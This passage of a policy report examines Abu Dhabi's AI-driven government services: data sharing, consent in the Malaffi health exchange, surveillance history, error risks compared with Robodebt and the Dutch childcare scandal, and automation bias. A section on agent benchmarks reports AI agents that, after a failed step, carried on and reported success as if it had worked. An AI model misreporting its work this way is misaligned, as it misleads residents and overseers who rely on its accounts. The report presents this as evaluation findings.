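Choosing the users at random removes that last problem. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues did this in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a study of 7,137 employees at 66 companies that used data from the software instead of a survey. Employees who used the assistant spent two fewer hours on email each week. The researchers, several of whom worked at Microsoft, found no change in the amount or type of other work people did, so the time saved didn't obviously produce anything an employer could measure.

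If all 35,000 licence holders in Abu Dhabi saved between 19 and 26 minutes on each of 220 working days, the government would gain 2.4 to 3.3 million hours a year. The actual figure could be lower, because some people will hardly use the software. It could also be much higher, because the models of late 2026 are far better than those of 2024 and would probably do much better on the Excel task. However good the models are, managers still have to put each official's spare 20 minutes to use, by giving the official more cases or cutting the queue.

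None of these trials measured whether residents got permits sooner. They also tested general office software, which is very different from AutoGov or AI that checks food import applications. They are most useful to Abu Dhabi as a warning that estimates, observed tasks and changes in output can produce three different results for the same tool.

### Measuring it properly

DGE could answer most of these questions with data it already has. It could start by publishing its definitions of "autonomously", "resolved" and "avoided", and the number of people enrolled in AutoGov. It would need an experiment to answer the rest.

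DGE could test AutoGov on car owners whose registration expires in the next three months by inviting a random half of them to switch it on. It would compare the two groups on late renewals, fines for driving an unregistered car, calls to the helpline, wrong payments and minutes spent in the app. Suppose 10% of drivers normally renew late and AutoGov halves that. If everyone invited signed up and nobody in the other group did, about 430 drivers in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. If only a fifth of those invited signed up, the late rate across the invited group would fall by one percentage point, and DGE would need around 13,500 drivers in each group. TAMM has three million active users, so DGE should be able to find enough drivers without difficulty.

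The food import pilot is even better suited to a trial. The food safety authority could randomly assign half of its applications to officials who see the AI's findings and half to officials who don't. It would record how long each importer waited and how much staff time each case took. Inspectors who didn't know which group a case came from could then recheck a sample from both, to see whether faster approvals were letting more spoiled food through.

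Finally, any time saved has to be weighed against the cost to the public. Time that AutoGov saves drivers or Copilot saves officials is worth something, but 13 billion dirhams could have paid for other things, including more staff at service centres that now close at 4 pm. To make the comparison possible, DGE would need to publish what each part of the programme costs and what it saves.

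## Who sees the data, and can residents refuse?

Residents can leave AutoGov switched off, but they have much less say over the record sharing behind it. This is easiest to see in healthcare, because the health regulator publishes its rules.

### Who can open a medical record

Malaffi, Arabic for "my file", pools Abu Dhabi's medical records so that a doctor at one hospital can read test results from another. This helps in emergencies, when patients may be unable to list their own medicines. The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *Policy on the Abu Dhabi Health Information Exchange (HIE)* (2020) requires every licensed hospital, clinic, pharmacy and diagnostic centre to join. The department can suspend or withdraw the licence of any that misses its deadline.

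Rashid reported that the exchange had 3.5 billion clinical records by August 2025. In *Malaffi reaches 3.5 billion clinical records*, the health company M42, whose subsidiary operates the exchange, reported 12.7 million patient profiles. That is about three for every resident of the emirate, so many of them must belong to visitors or people who have since left. The records now include mental health test results and more than 160,000 reports on how patients' genes affect their response to medicines.

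M42 also counted 53,476 authorised users. Under the policy, they may use the records for treatment, payment and running a health facility, but not for marketing or to look up someone they aren't treating. The operator must log every access in a file that nobody can alter. In an emergency, a doctor can "break the seal" on a record after confirming that the patient needs immediate care, and the software logs this.

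These rules are sensible, but the policy does not appear to give patients a way to see who has opened their file. Estonia lets people check this for many government databases. Malaffi already has to keep the access log, so Abu Dhabi could probably offer the same cheaply.

Users of Riayati, the federal health exchange, can also see Malaffi data, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Ministry of Health and Prevention and Department of Health Abu Dhabi partnership*. The Department of Health can use Malaffi to trace infections, check vaccination rates and plan changes to how it pays for care.

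The policy does not list police investigations among its examples of permitted uses. But the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *Privacy Notice* for Sahatna, a health app that draws on Malaffi, allows the department to use personal information "to cooperate with governmental investigations". Most countries let investigators see medical records in some cases, but the notice omits the important detail of who has to approve the request.

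### Whether a patient can say no

According to Rashid, Abu Dhabi's rules allow sharing through Malaffi without a patient's written consent. The policy itself requires hospitals to ask for consent, yet makes participation "mandatory" for all patients. The consent form covers past and future records, and every facility that might send or receive them. If consent is "unavailable for any reason", the hospital must share the records anyway.

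The department gives the example of old records, where tracking down every former patient would be impractical. But "any reason" could easily include a patient's refusal to sign. If it does, the records would be handled the same way whether or not the patient signed.

Hospitals explain the rule in different ways. Kanad Hospital tells patients in its *Patient Data Privacy Notice* that sharing through Malaffi "does not depend on your consent", though they can ask for restrictions and object to some uses. The hospital group Mediclinic told its staff in *We are Guardians of Patient Privacy* (2025) that patients who don't consent to the use of their data can't be treated, except in emergencies. It said "specific processes apply" to a patient who objects to Malaffi, but didn't describe them. Sahatna users can also object, but the department can reject the objection if the law allows it to.

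In December 2020 the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi said that its new privacy standard would ensure "patients' right to control access" to their data, according to its *DoH AAMEN Programme*. That right seems weaker in practice, since a patient can ask the hospital that made a record to limit who sees it, but the Malaffi policy doesn't oblige the hospital to agree.

In Dubai, by contrast, NABIDH (2021), a leaflet about the emirate's health exchange, told patients that participation was voluntary and that they could opt out with a form. If a patient opts out, a doctor may miss an allergy or repeat a scan. Abu Dhabi could reduce that risk by hiding the records of people who opt out but letting doctors open them through the emergency access it already has.

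The policy already makes an exception for some patients. It defines a "VIP patient" as someone the operator has identified as a VIP, and whose data has "increased levels of control". Hospitals must keep a VIP's records off the exchange except as the department directs. Famous patients face a greater risk from curious staff, but a nurse being treated at the hospital where she works might have just as much reason to want her colleagues kept out of her records.

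### Refusing the AI but keeping the doctor

Malaffi also estimates each patient's risk of diabetes, heart failure, kidney disease, stroke and other conditions. It calculates the scores from diagnoses and laboratory results already on the exchange and shows them to authorised doctors, according to Zawya's *Department of Health and Malaffi use AI to predict patients' future risk*. Patients are never asked for new information, so they have no obvious moment to object.

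Rashid could not establish whether a patient can refuse this analysis and still have their records shared for treatment. The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025) comes closest to an answer. It requires health providers to tell patients that they can refuse AI-driven services "where applicable", but it doesn't define that phrase or mention Malaffi by name.

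The right to opt out might apply only to separate services, such as a symptom checker that a patient chooses to open. A hospital would probably read it this way, since the risk scores are part of the system doctors use to view records. But another clause limits the use of patient data to what consent agreements, healthcare regulations and the department's policies permit. The consent wording in the Malaffi policy covers sharing and does not mention AI. A patient could reasonably argue that agreeing to let a cardiologist see their blood tests did not include letting software predict a stroke. The department could reply that its own policies permit this use.

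Whether residents can refuse is still an open question, but patients have a firmer right to know. Health providers must tell patients when AI contributes to a clinical decision, and the department can punish those that don't. The International Bar Association's *How is AI in healthcare being regulated in the UAE?* describes the department's earlier AI policy as binding in effect, despite being called a policy.

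The department is due to revise the standard in October 2026. It could then let patients hide their risk scores while leaving the rest of the record visible. Some people would rather not know they have a high risk of kidney disease, and others may worry about an insurer finding out. Most would probably keep the scores visible, because an early warning of diabetes is useful.

### What the data protection law leaves out

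In much of Europe, a patient could take this kind of dispute to a data protection authority. The UAE also has a data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, which came into force in January 2022. It borrows heavily from the European Union's rules, according to Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* (2024). But it exempts government data, government entities that handle personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities, as Clyde & Co's *UAE issues landmark personal data protection law* (2021) explains.

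DGE is a government entity, so the law almost certainly gives residents no rights against it. As a result, car owners may have more rights against their insurer than against the government that registers their cars.

Even the rights against companies may be hard to use. The government was supposed to publish regulations within six months of issuing the law, but had not done so by 6 January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE*. Once the regulations are published, companies get another six months to comply. ATB Legal's *Data Protection in the UAE* describes repeated delays and advises readers to confirm that the regulations are in force before relying on them.

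A separate federal law, passed in 2019, covers health data. *Electronically Processed Personal Health Data Privacy Protection in the UAE*, an academic study, describes a general ban on using patient information without written consent. The Department of Health relies on its powers as regulator and on an Abu Dhabi health insurance regulation to require sharing through Malaffi without consent. The public rules for medical records are much more detailed than those for parking fines or trade licences, but the department that enforces them also started Malaffi and wants every patient in it.

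There is a similar conflict at the federal level. A 2021 law created the Emirates Data Office, whose head reports to the Cabinet each year. In June 2026 the government announced a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which combines data regulation with AI oversight and digital government. The minister for AI leads the authority, which also reports to the Cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The same minister will therefore both promote AI and regulate the data it uses. Even an independent authority could do little about TAMM unless the government removed the exemption for its own entities.

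Within Abu Dhabi, DGE approves connections between agencies' databases and runs the app that depends on them. It also issues data standards and regulations for other departments, and the Department of Health's AI standard refers to them. DGE answers to the Executive Council, which approved the digital strategy, but no independent data regulator appears to oversee DGE. The Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority audits the emirate's public bodies, which is a different job from deciding residents' privacy complaints.

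Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone, has its own data protection law and a commissioner who enforces it against companies there. The government could give a similar office power over its departments. In an absolute monarchy, the ruler could still overrule or replace the commissioner, but if the office published its decisions, it would be harder to ignore a complaint quietly.

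### What residents can decline

A user's consent to AutoGov covers only what the app does for them, not which agencies can look at their records. A resident who renews everything at a service counter is still in the same databases, and the clerk presumably uses the same connections to check for fines.

| | Can a resident decline? |
|---|---|
| AutoGov | Yes |
| The TAMM app | Yes, by using a service centre, but the records stay linked |
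| Data sharing between agencies | No opt-out in the public descriptions |
| Sharing of medical records through Malaffi | They can ask, with no guarantee |
| AI risk scores in Malaffi | Unclear |
| Health marketing from Sahatna | Yes |
| Cameras on public roads | No |

Some data sharing is unavoidable. A driver can't reasonably ask the police to hide unpaid fines from the office that renews registrations, and no government lets people opt out of its tax or vehicle records. Residents have a stronger case for a choice when an agency wants to use their data for something new. Sharing documents under the "Once only" policy saves a lot of photocopying, but it also means that someone who hands over a tenancy contract to get a parking permit may not know who else will read it.

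More data links are still being added. In October 2025 the Department of Government Enablement announced an agreement between the emirate's transport agency and Al Etihad Credit Bureau, which keeps people's credit histories, for "data collaboration for urban reach and analytics". This may involve only totals for whole neighbourhoods, which would be harmless. The announcement is unclear on this, and residents have no obvious way to find out.

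Medical records could be linked to other data too. The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *Health Information Exchange Standards* (2026) require hospitals to send Malaffi each patient's Emirates ID and passport details, nationality, phone number and email address. Residents also use their Emirates ID to set up their TAMM login. Anyone with access to both systems could therefore easily match a medical file to a TAMM account, so residents' privacy depends almost entirely on who has that access.

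### Cameras on the roads

Lootah told Yovchev that the AI monitoring Abu Dhabi's 625 or more road cameras helps municipal teams see what is happening across the city. Spotting a hazard such as a stalled lorry doesn't require identifying the driver, and a system that did only that could delete nearly all its footage within minutes. If it also recorded number plates, it could show where someone drives every day. DGE does not appear to have said whether the software reads plates, how long it keeps the footage or whether the police can search it.

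The Department of Municipalities and Transport has a partnership with Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, "for smart surveillance and public safety systems". The Department of Government Enablement announced it on 15 October 2025 in the statement that introduced AutoGov. The partnership and AutoGov come from different departments, and the statement does not connect Hikvision to TAMM or to the 625 cameras. The choice of company will still worry human rights groups. The United States put Hikvision on a trade blacklist in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in China's Xinjiang region. Hikvision has denied complicity in abuses there.

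Abu Dhabi launched its older camera network, Falcon Eye, in 2016. Officials said at the time that it would monitor traffic violations and detect people gathering where they were not allowed to. Protests are effectively banned in the UAE, so detecting gatherings serves a political purpose as well as public safety.

### Spyware and ToTok

The best-documented cases of surveillance involve phones. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. Instead of opening it, he sent the messages to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The researchers found that the link would have installed spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, giving the operator access to his calls, messages, microphone and camera. They concluded that the operator was probably the UAE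 government. The authorities arrested Mansoor the following March, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison over his social media posts.

In January 2019 Reuters reported on Project Raven, a team in Abu Dhabi that included former American intelligence staff and hacked the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials for the UAE. In September 2021 three of the former intelligence staff agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US charges over hacking and the export of military technology.

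ToTok is a closer parallel to TAMM because people chose to install it. It was a free messaging and video app that worked in the UAE, where the authorities restricted most internet calling services. In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials and its own investigation, that the Emirati government used ToTok to follow its users' conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. Surveillance through a popular app can take much less effort than hacking phones one at a time, because users install the app and grant the permissions themselves.

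Emirati officials have rejected much of this. After the Reuters report, Anwar Gargash, then minister of state for foreign affairs, said the country had a cyber capability but did not target friendly countries or American citizens. ToTok's founders denied it was a spying tool, and the telecoms regulator said the law prohibited illegal interception. When journalists published new allegations about NSO's spyware in 2021, the foreign ministry called the claims about the UAE false. These denials are hard to reconcile with the American settlement, in which the three men accepted responsibility for conduct that included hacking.

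None of these reports involved TAMM, and the most serious hacking they describe did not require a services app. Still, they give reason to doubt that officials would refrain from using helpful data just because it was collected for another purpose.

### TAMM and the police

TAMM already works with Abu Dhabi Police. Traffic fines and driving licences have to come from police systems, and in October 2025 DGE announced a collaboration with the police and the Family Development Foundation on "AI-powered family and social care services". These arrangements send police information and services to residents, but the concern is about residents' data going to the police.

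Critics who call the app a surveillance system have not identified a case in which police or security agencies used TAMM data to investigate or punish someone for their politics. This is only weak reassurance, because an agency that did so would have good reason to keep it secret. The data protection law exempts security authorities, and DGE does not appear to publish the number of requests it receives from them. Security agencies could probably get the data, but public evidence that they have done so is lacking.

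DGE could make its assurances easier to believe without slowing down routine services such as licence renewals. It could publish a list of the agencies connected to AD Connect, the data exchange behind TAMM, showing which records each agency can see and how many searches it makes. It could also require a judge's approval before a security agency searches service records, and report how often judges refuse.

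### What Edelman's 86% measures

The 86% trust figure that Rashid cited comes from Edelman's online survey. The 2025 edition had more than 33,000 respondents in 28 countries, or nearly 1,200 in each. If the 2026 sample was similar, random error would be only about three percentage points, so sample size isn't the main problem.

In recent editions, Edelman has asked people to rate an institution from one to nine and counted anyone who chose six or more as trusting it. The 86% therefore includes people with only mild confidence. An online survey also probably reaches more office workers than construction workers, who work long hours and may not read the languages it uses. Migrant labourers make up a large part of the population, and some deal with the government in very different circumstances from a bank employee's.

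It is also unclear how freely people answer online surveys. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the UAE 18 points out of 100 in its 2025 report and classed it as "not free". The country's cybercrime law allows prison sentences of up to five years for mocking the state or damaging its reputation online. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of activists and dissidents. The authorities said the defendants had created a terrorist organisation, while Human Rights Watch called the trial unfair. People who have followed these cases might well give a stranger's survey the answers they consider safe.

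Researchers can estimate how much this matters with a list experiment, in which people see several statements and report only how many they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. A random half also see an extra statement, such as "I support the government". The difference between the two groups' averages shows roughly what share of people agree with the extra statement.

List experiments in other countries have produced very different results. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of people in China expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments. Timothy Frye and colleagues used the same method to study support for Vladimir Putin in Russia in 2015 and found a gap of less than ten points. A ten-point gap in the UAE would leave trust at 76%, well above the 53% that Edelman reported elsewhere.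 A gap as large as China's would leave it at around 46–66%, a fairly ordinary level. Nobody can know which is closer without running the experiment in the UAE.

Much of the trust is probably sincere. The country is safe and rich, and its public services work well. Most residents are foreigners who chose to move there, and those who dislike the government can leave, which removes them from the survey. But a person can trust a government to keep the streets safe and still not want it to read their medical file. A better survey would ask people in Abu Dhabi whether they would let AutoGov pay a bill and whether they would object to police seeing their TAMM records.

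### Foreign residents

Foreign residents arguably gain the most from TAMM. They have visas and identity cards to renew, on top of the paperwork for cars and homes, and a missed deadline can put their right to stay at risk. They are also in the weakest position to object to how the government uses their data. Many have a residence visa through their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. The authorities can also deport a foreigner on grounds of security or public interest without a criminal conviction.

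In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 57 Bangladeshis to prison, three of them for life, within days of their protests in the UAE against Bangladesh's government. The UAE's president pardoned them that September, and the authorities arranged their deportation. Nobody has suggested that TAMM data played any part in the case, but a foreign worker who heard about it would be unlikely to write an angry complaint about data sharing.

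Medical records carry a particular risk for foreign residents. The UAE tests foreigners for HIV when they apply for residence and can deport those who test positive. The Malaffi policy lists HIV status as sensitive information that may need extra restrictions, but it also lets the Department of Health use patient data to investigate communicable diseases. Foreigners therefore have more reason than citizens to worry about who will see an HIV test result, and some may avoid the test, which is bad for them and for public health.

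The government could reduce this fear by barring immigration officials from using Malaffi and promising that a test outside the visa process will never affect someone's residency. It would have to publish these protections in the languages migrant workers read, so that workers know about them when deciding whether to get tested.

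## What happens when the system is wrong?

TAMM handles so many transactions that even a very low error rate would affect many people. Lootah told Yovchev that 96% of yearly transactions are autonomous, which comes to about 16.3 million. If one in a thousand of those went wrong, there would be about 16,000 errors a year, or 45 a day. At one in ten thousand, there would be about 1,600 a year. These rates are only illustrations, and the true one could be much lower or higher.

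A wrong condition in the software affects every application it covers, so a single bad update could cause most of a year's errors. Officials working by hand also make mistakes, possibly more often, but a clerk who misreads a date usually gets only one file wrong.

### Four kinds of mistake

A wrong payment is usually the easiest mistake to fix. Suppose AutoGov pays a water bill that is ten times too high because of a faulty meter. The resident will probably notice the missing money and ask for it back. A quick refund would settle most cases, although someone with little in the bank might miss a rent payment before the money arrives.

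A missed renewal is harder to notice, because nothing happens. A car owner may first hear about an expired registration from a traffic officer.

Wrongly refusing a permit can do damage that an appeal won't undo. If the food import system rejects a shipment of cheese by mistake and the official agrees, the cheese may spoil before anyone looks at the case again. Importers have good reason to complain about a wrong refusal but not about a wrong approval, so wrong approvals could continue until people fall ill.

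False health warnings may be the most common error of all, because any system that tries to catch a disease early will also flag people who never develop it. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients will develop diabetes. If the software flags 40 of those 50 and one in ten of the other 950, doctors will see 135 warnings, 95 of them false. It is normal in screening for false warnings to outnumber true ones, and often acceptable, since a follow-up blood test is cheap. Al Hassan told Rashid that diagnosis stays with the doctor "because the doctor can add context", which is the right arrangement for such a tool.

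### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. When the two didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find their old payslips, the software could spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

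Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits don't have one. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, lose her job, and correctly claim benefits for the second half. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and she would have to prove that she hadn't.

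Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. By late 2016 the agency was sending out about 20,000 letters a week.

Officials had several chances to stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before it began, that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal overturned some of these debts. The agency kept sending letters and didn't appeal the rulings, although an appeal could have led to a public decision on the whole scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but the government left the advice in draft. The government was counting on the recovered money in the federal budget. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later criticised officials for giving "little thought" to the people affected, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement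 for Robodebt victims*.

The scheme became a scandal because people compared their letters. Volunteers collected hundreds of stories on a website called #NotMyDebt, journalists followed them up, and senators held an inquiry. Legal aid lawyers then brought a test case for Deanna Amato, a council employee, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

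By then, the government had used the scheme to wrongly accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money, and some had gone without food or died by suicide, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

Redress took more than a decade from the scheme's start. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$720 million paid on unlawful debts. A class action settlement added about A$112 million, which Services Australia distributed in 2022, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. That deal came before the royal commission uncovered what officials had known, so the victims' lawyers appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new money averages A$3,800 each.

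Victims had to register by 6 March 2026 to get a share of the settlement, or lose their claim, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Courts need some way to close a case, but the deadline was unfortunate for people who had received debts partly because they didn't answer a letter in time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) explains that the model used nationality as a predictor. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials saw the score but not the reasons for it.

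Officials used the software to select parents for investigation, then decided themselves what those parents owed. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childminder's bill, officials could demand the whole year's allowance back, often tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority believed the law gave it no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. An anti-fraud team also stopped payments to hundreds of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The model made discrimination worse, but many of these families would have been in financial trouble even without it.

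The authority received warnings here too. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of parents, and Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, had been fighting their cases for years. From 2018, journalists at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported on the cases, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

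The state cancelled debts, promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and offered more to parents with larger losses. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. Many had to wait years for officials to assess their full losses, because the value of a lost house or a failed marriage is hard to calculate. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

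### Which lessons carry over

Neither system used a language model, and language models could make some of these failures easier to avoid. Robodebt averaged people's income partly because checking payslips took so much staff time. Current AI could read the payslips cheaply and send the unclear ones to a person.

But a better model would not have fixed the main problem. Robodebt's software correctly applied a rule that the law didn't allow, so it could have passed any test of whether the code matched the instructions. Findings linked to specific clauses, like those in Abu Dhabi's food import pilot, might have helped, because anyone looking for the clause that permitted averaging would have found none. They would have helped less in the Netherlands, where the links would have led to a real law that officials and judges were interpreting too harshly.

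Both governments also expected people to prove their innocence with old paperwork. AutoGov doesn't claim back benefits, but its users could have the same difficulty in a dispute, since people who no longer handle their own renewals may not keep the receipts. It would help if users could download a record of everything AutoGov has done for them and the data it relied on.

In both countries, people inside the government knew about the problem, but the scheme continued until lawyers, journalists and politicians forced it to stop. Abu Dhabi has courts but no elected parliament that can force a department to hand over its memos. Residents also risk prosecution under the cybercrime law if they criticise the state online, so a local version of #NotMyDebt would be dangerous to run. However, elections didn't prevent either scandal, and Abu Dhabi's leaders could quickly end a bad scheme if someone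 told them about it.

### Whether officials catch the AI's mistakes

The government's main safeguard is that officials make the final decision, which only helps if they notice when the AI is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence "automation bias", and the research on it is more mixed than people often assume.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants, to test whether people are more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the experiments. This is only partly reassuring, because officials who trust bad advice equally from both sources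 would produce the same result.

The researchers also looked for "selective adherence", or following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. The citizens did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, but the civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which broke shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade, and there is no reason to expect it in a country without such a scandal.

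A newer experiment is more worrying for permit applicants. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes showing more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some were told that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. The teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often in both cases, but they were significantly less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if it came from the AI. This widened the gap in fairness by 22%, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Megalokonomou attributes this to people taking strictness in a machine as a sign of competence.

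If food inspectors think the same way, a wrong refusal is the mistake they are most likely to accept. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most. Abu Dhabi's AI training might therefore make officials less likely to question the tools, even as they use them more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. In a permit office, approving the AI's finding might take one click, while rejecting it might take a written explanation and a talk with a manager. DGE could reduce this problem by making both choices equally quick.

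But some evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little reason to care about the answer. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts doing work that suited their field. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for participants from the military academy at West Point. An experienced inspector is much more like these experts than like the online workers.

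However, participants in that last experiment gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an official may see the AI's finding first. Experiments also tend to be short, while an inspector might check findings every day for years. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that people get worse at detecting errors as they get used to highly automated work. Time pressure and complicated tasks can make people rely on the software more, while having to answer for a decision makes them rely on it less, according to research that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews. A target of approving permits within minutes would add time pressure, which could make officials rely on the software more.

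Warning people about an AI's errors helps somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that in one medical classification task, 93% of people who had been told about the AI's errors said they noticed some, against 81.6% of people who hadn't. A stronger measure would copy airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. The food safety authority could add a few deliberately wrong findings to each inspector's weekly work and correct them before they affect an importer. If inspectors caught nine out of ten, the promise of human decisions would mean a lot, but if they caught only three, the authority would know that it needed a different safeguard.

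### How reliably AI agents follow written rules

Officials don't check AutoGov's renewals one by one, so the software has to be reliable. Researchers have recently tested AI agents on similar work, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim under a company's written policy.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 such tasks and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if it left every record exactly right. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 58.3%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks.

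That second number is better than it looks, because the model must be very reliable on about half the tasks and poor on many of the others. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. A government that tests an agent thoroughly could therefore find the tasks it does well and use it only for those.

In about 80% of failures, the agent couldn't recover when a step went wrong, such as when a search returned nothing, and sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. In AutoGov, an agent like this might fail to find a car's inspection certificate and still tell the owner that the registration was done. In about 10% of failures, an update went through but left the records wrong.

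In October, Salesforce researchers published a similar test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026). Salesforce sells customer service software. Sixteen systems completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of 555 tasks correctly. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided doing anything forbidden 91.2% of the time but completed the whole task correctly only 66.8% of the time. The systems sometimes obeyed the rules without getting customers what they were entitled to. In a public service, such a system could avoid making wrong payments but still fail to issue an applicant's disability card.

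In one example, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply to the customer was correct, and only the doubled loyalty points revealed the mistake. Judging the agents by their replies alone would have overstated their success rate by about 11 percentage points. DGE should consider this when it reports how many conversations the TAMM assistant resolves.

Neither test included the strongest models available in December 2026, which would probably do better. The tasks are also harder than a routine renewal, because the agent has to get information from a customer who doesn't volunteer it. If AutoGov mostly follows a fixed sequence of steps, these failure rates don't apply to it and are a good reason to keep it that way. A fixed sequence can still go wrong when a record is out of date, but it can stop and alert the owner whenever a step fails.

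### How far Abu Dhabi's safeguards reach

Abu Dhabi's system links its findings to clauses, which makes it easier to catch an AI that has applied the wrong rule. This helps less when the AI applies the right rule to the wrong facts. If the software misreads the date on a health certificate and calculates that it is 41 days old instead of 14, the finding will cite the correct clause and still be wrong. An importer who sees the finding could spot the mistake immediately, so DGE should show applicants the same page as the official.

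CairoScene reported that Machine-Readable Government is also not meant to decide high-stakes cases by itself. Such a rule would probably have stopped Robodebt, where software calculated people's benefit debts with very little human checking, but not the Dutch scandal, where officials made the decisions themselves. A risk score used to choose whom officials investigate can do serious harm even if officials make the final decision, and the rule as reported doesn't mention risk scores.

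The exclusion also comes from Machine-Readable Government, not AutoGov. A missed renewal of a disability card or an Emirates ID could easily affect someone's access to essential services, even though no AI decided against them. DGE could extend the protection by having a person check every failed renewal before the document expires.

Residents can complain about TAMM by phone, email or web form, according to Square Yards' *TAMM Abu Dhabi*. Who has to fix the mistake is less clear. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) says it is "not a service delivery department" and supports the entities that provide services. If a car registration fails, the fault could lie with DGE's software, the transport authority's records, the police's list of fines, the insurer or the resident's bank. Each could honestly believe another was responsible. A good complaints system would give the resident one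 case number and require DGE to find the source of the error.

A complaint can get a mistake fixed without an appeal, which is a formal challenge to a decision. Abu Dhabi's own courts can hear cases against government bodies, and a court of appeal and a Court of Cassation sit above the courts of first instance. The Abu Dhabi Judicial Department put its first services on the TAMM app in October 2025, according to the Department of Government Enablement. That could eventually make it easier to start a case from the app where the problem arose.

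Going to court is reasonable for a company that has lost a container of food, but a driver wrongly charged 400 dirhams could spend more than that on an hour of a lawyer's time. Foreign residents may also be reluctant to sue the government that issues their visas. For small mistakes, a free administrative appeal, decided within two weeks by someone outside the department, would be much more useful. It is unclear whether people can appeal failed AutoGov renewals this way.

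### Who pays for an AutoGov mistake

Suppose a software fault blocks the payment when AutoGov tries to renew a driver's insurance and registration on the day they expire. The driver, who hasn't thought about the car's paperwork in three years, hits a parked car the next morning and causes 80,000 dirhams of damage. The insurer says there was no policy. A refund wouldn't help, because AutoGov never took any money.

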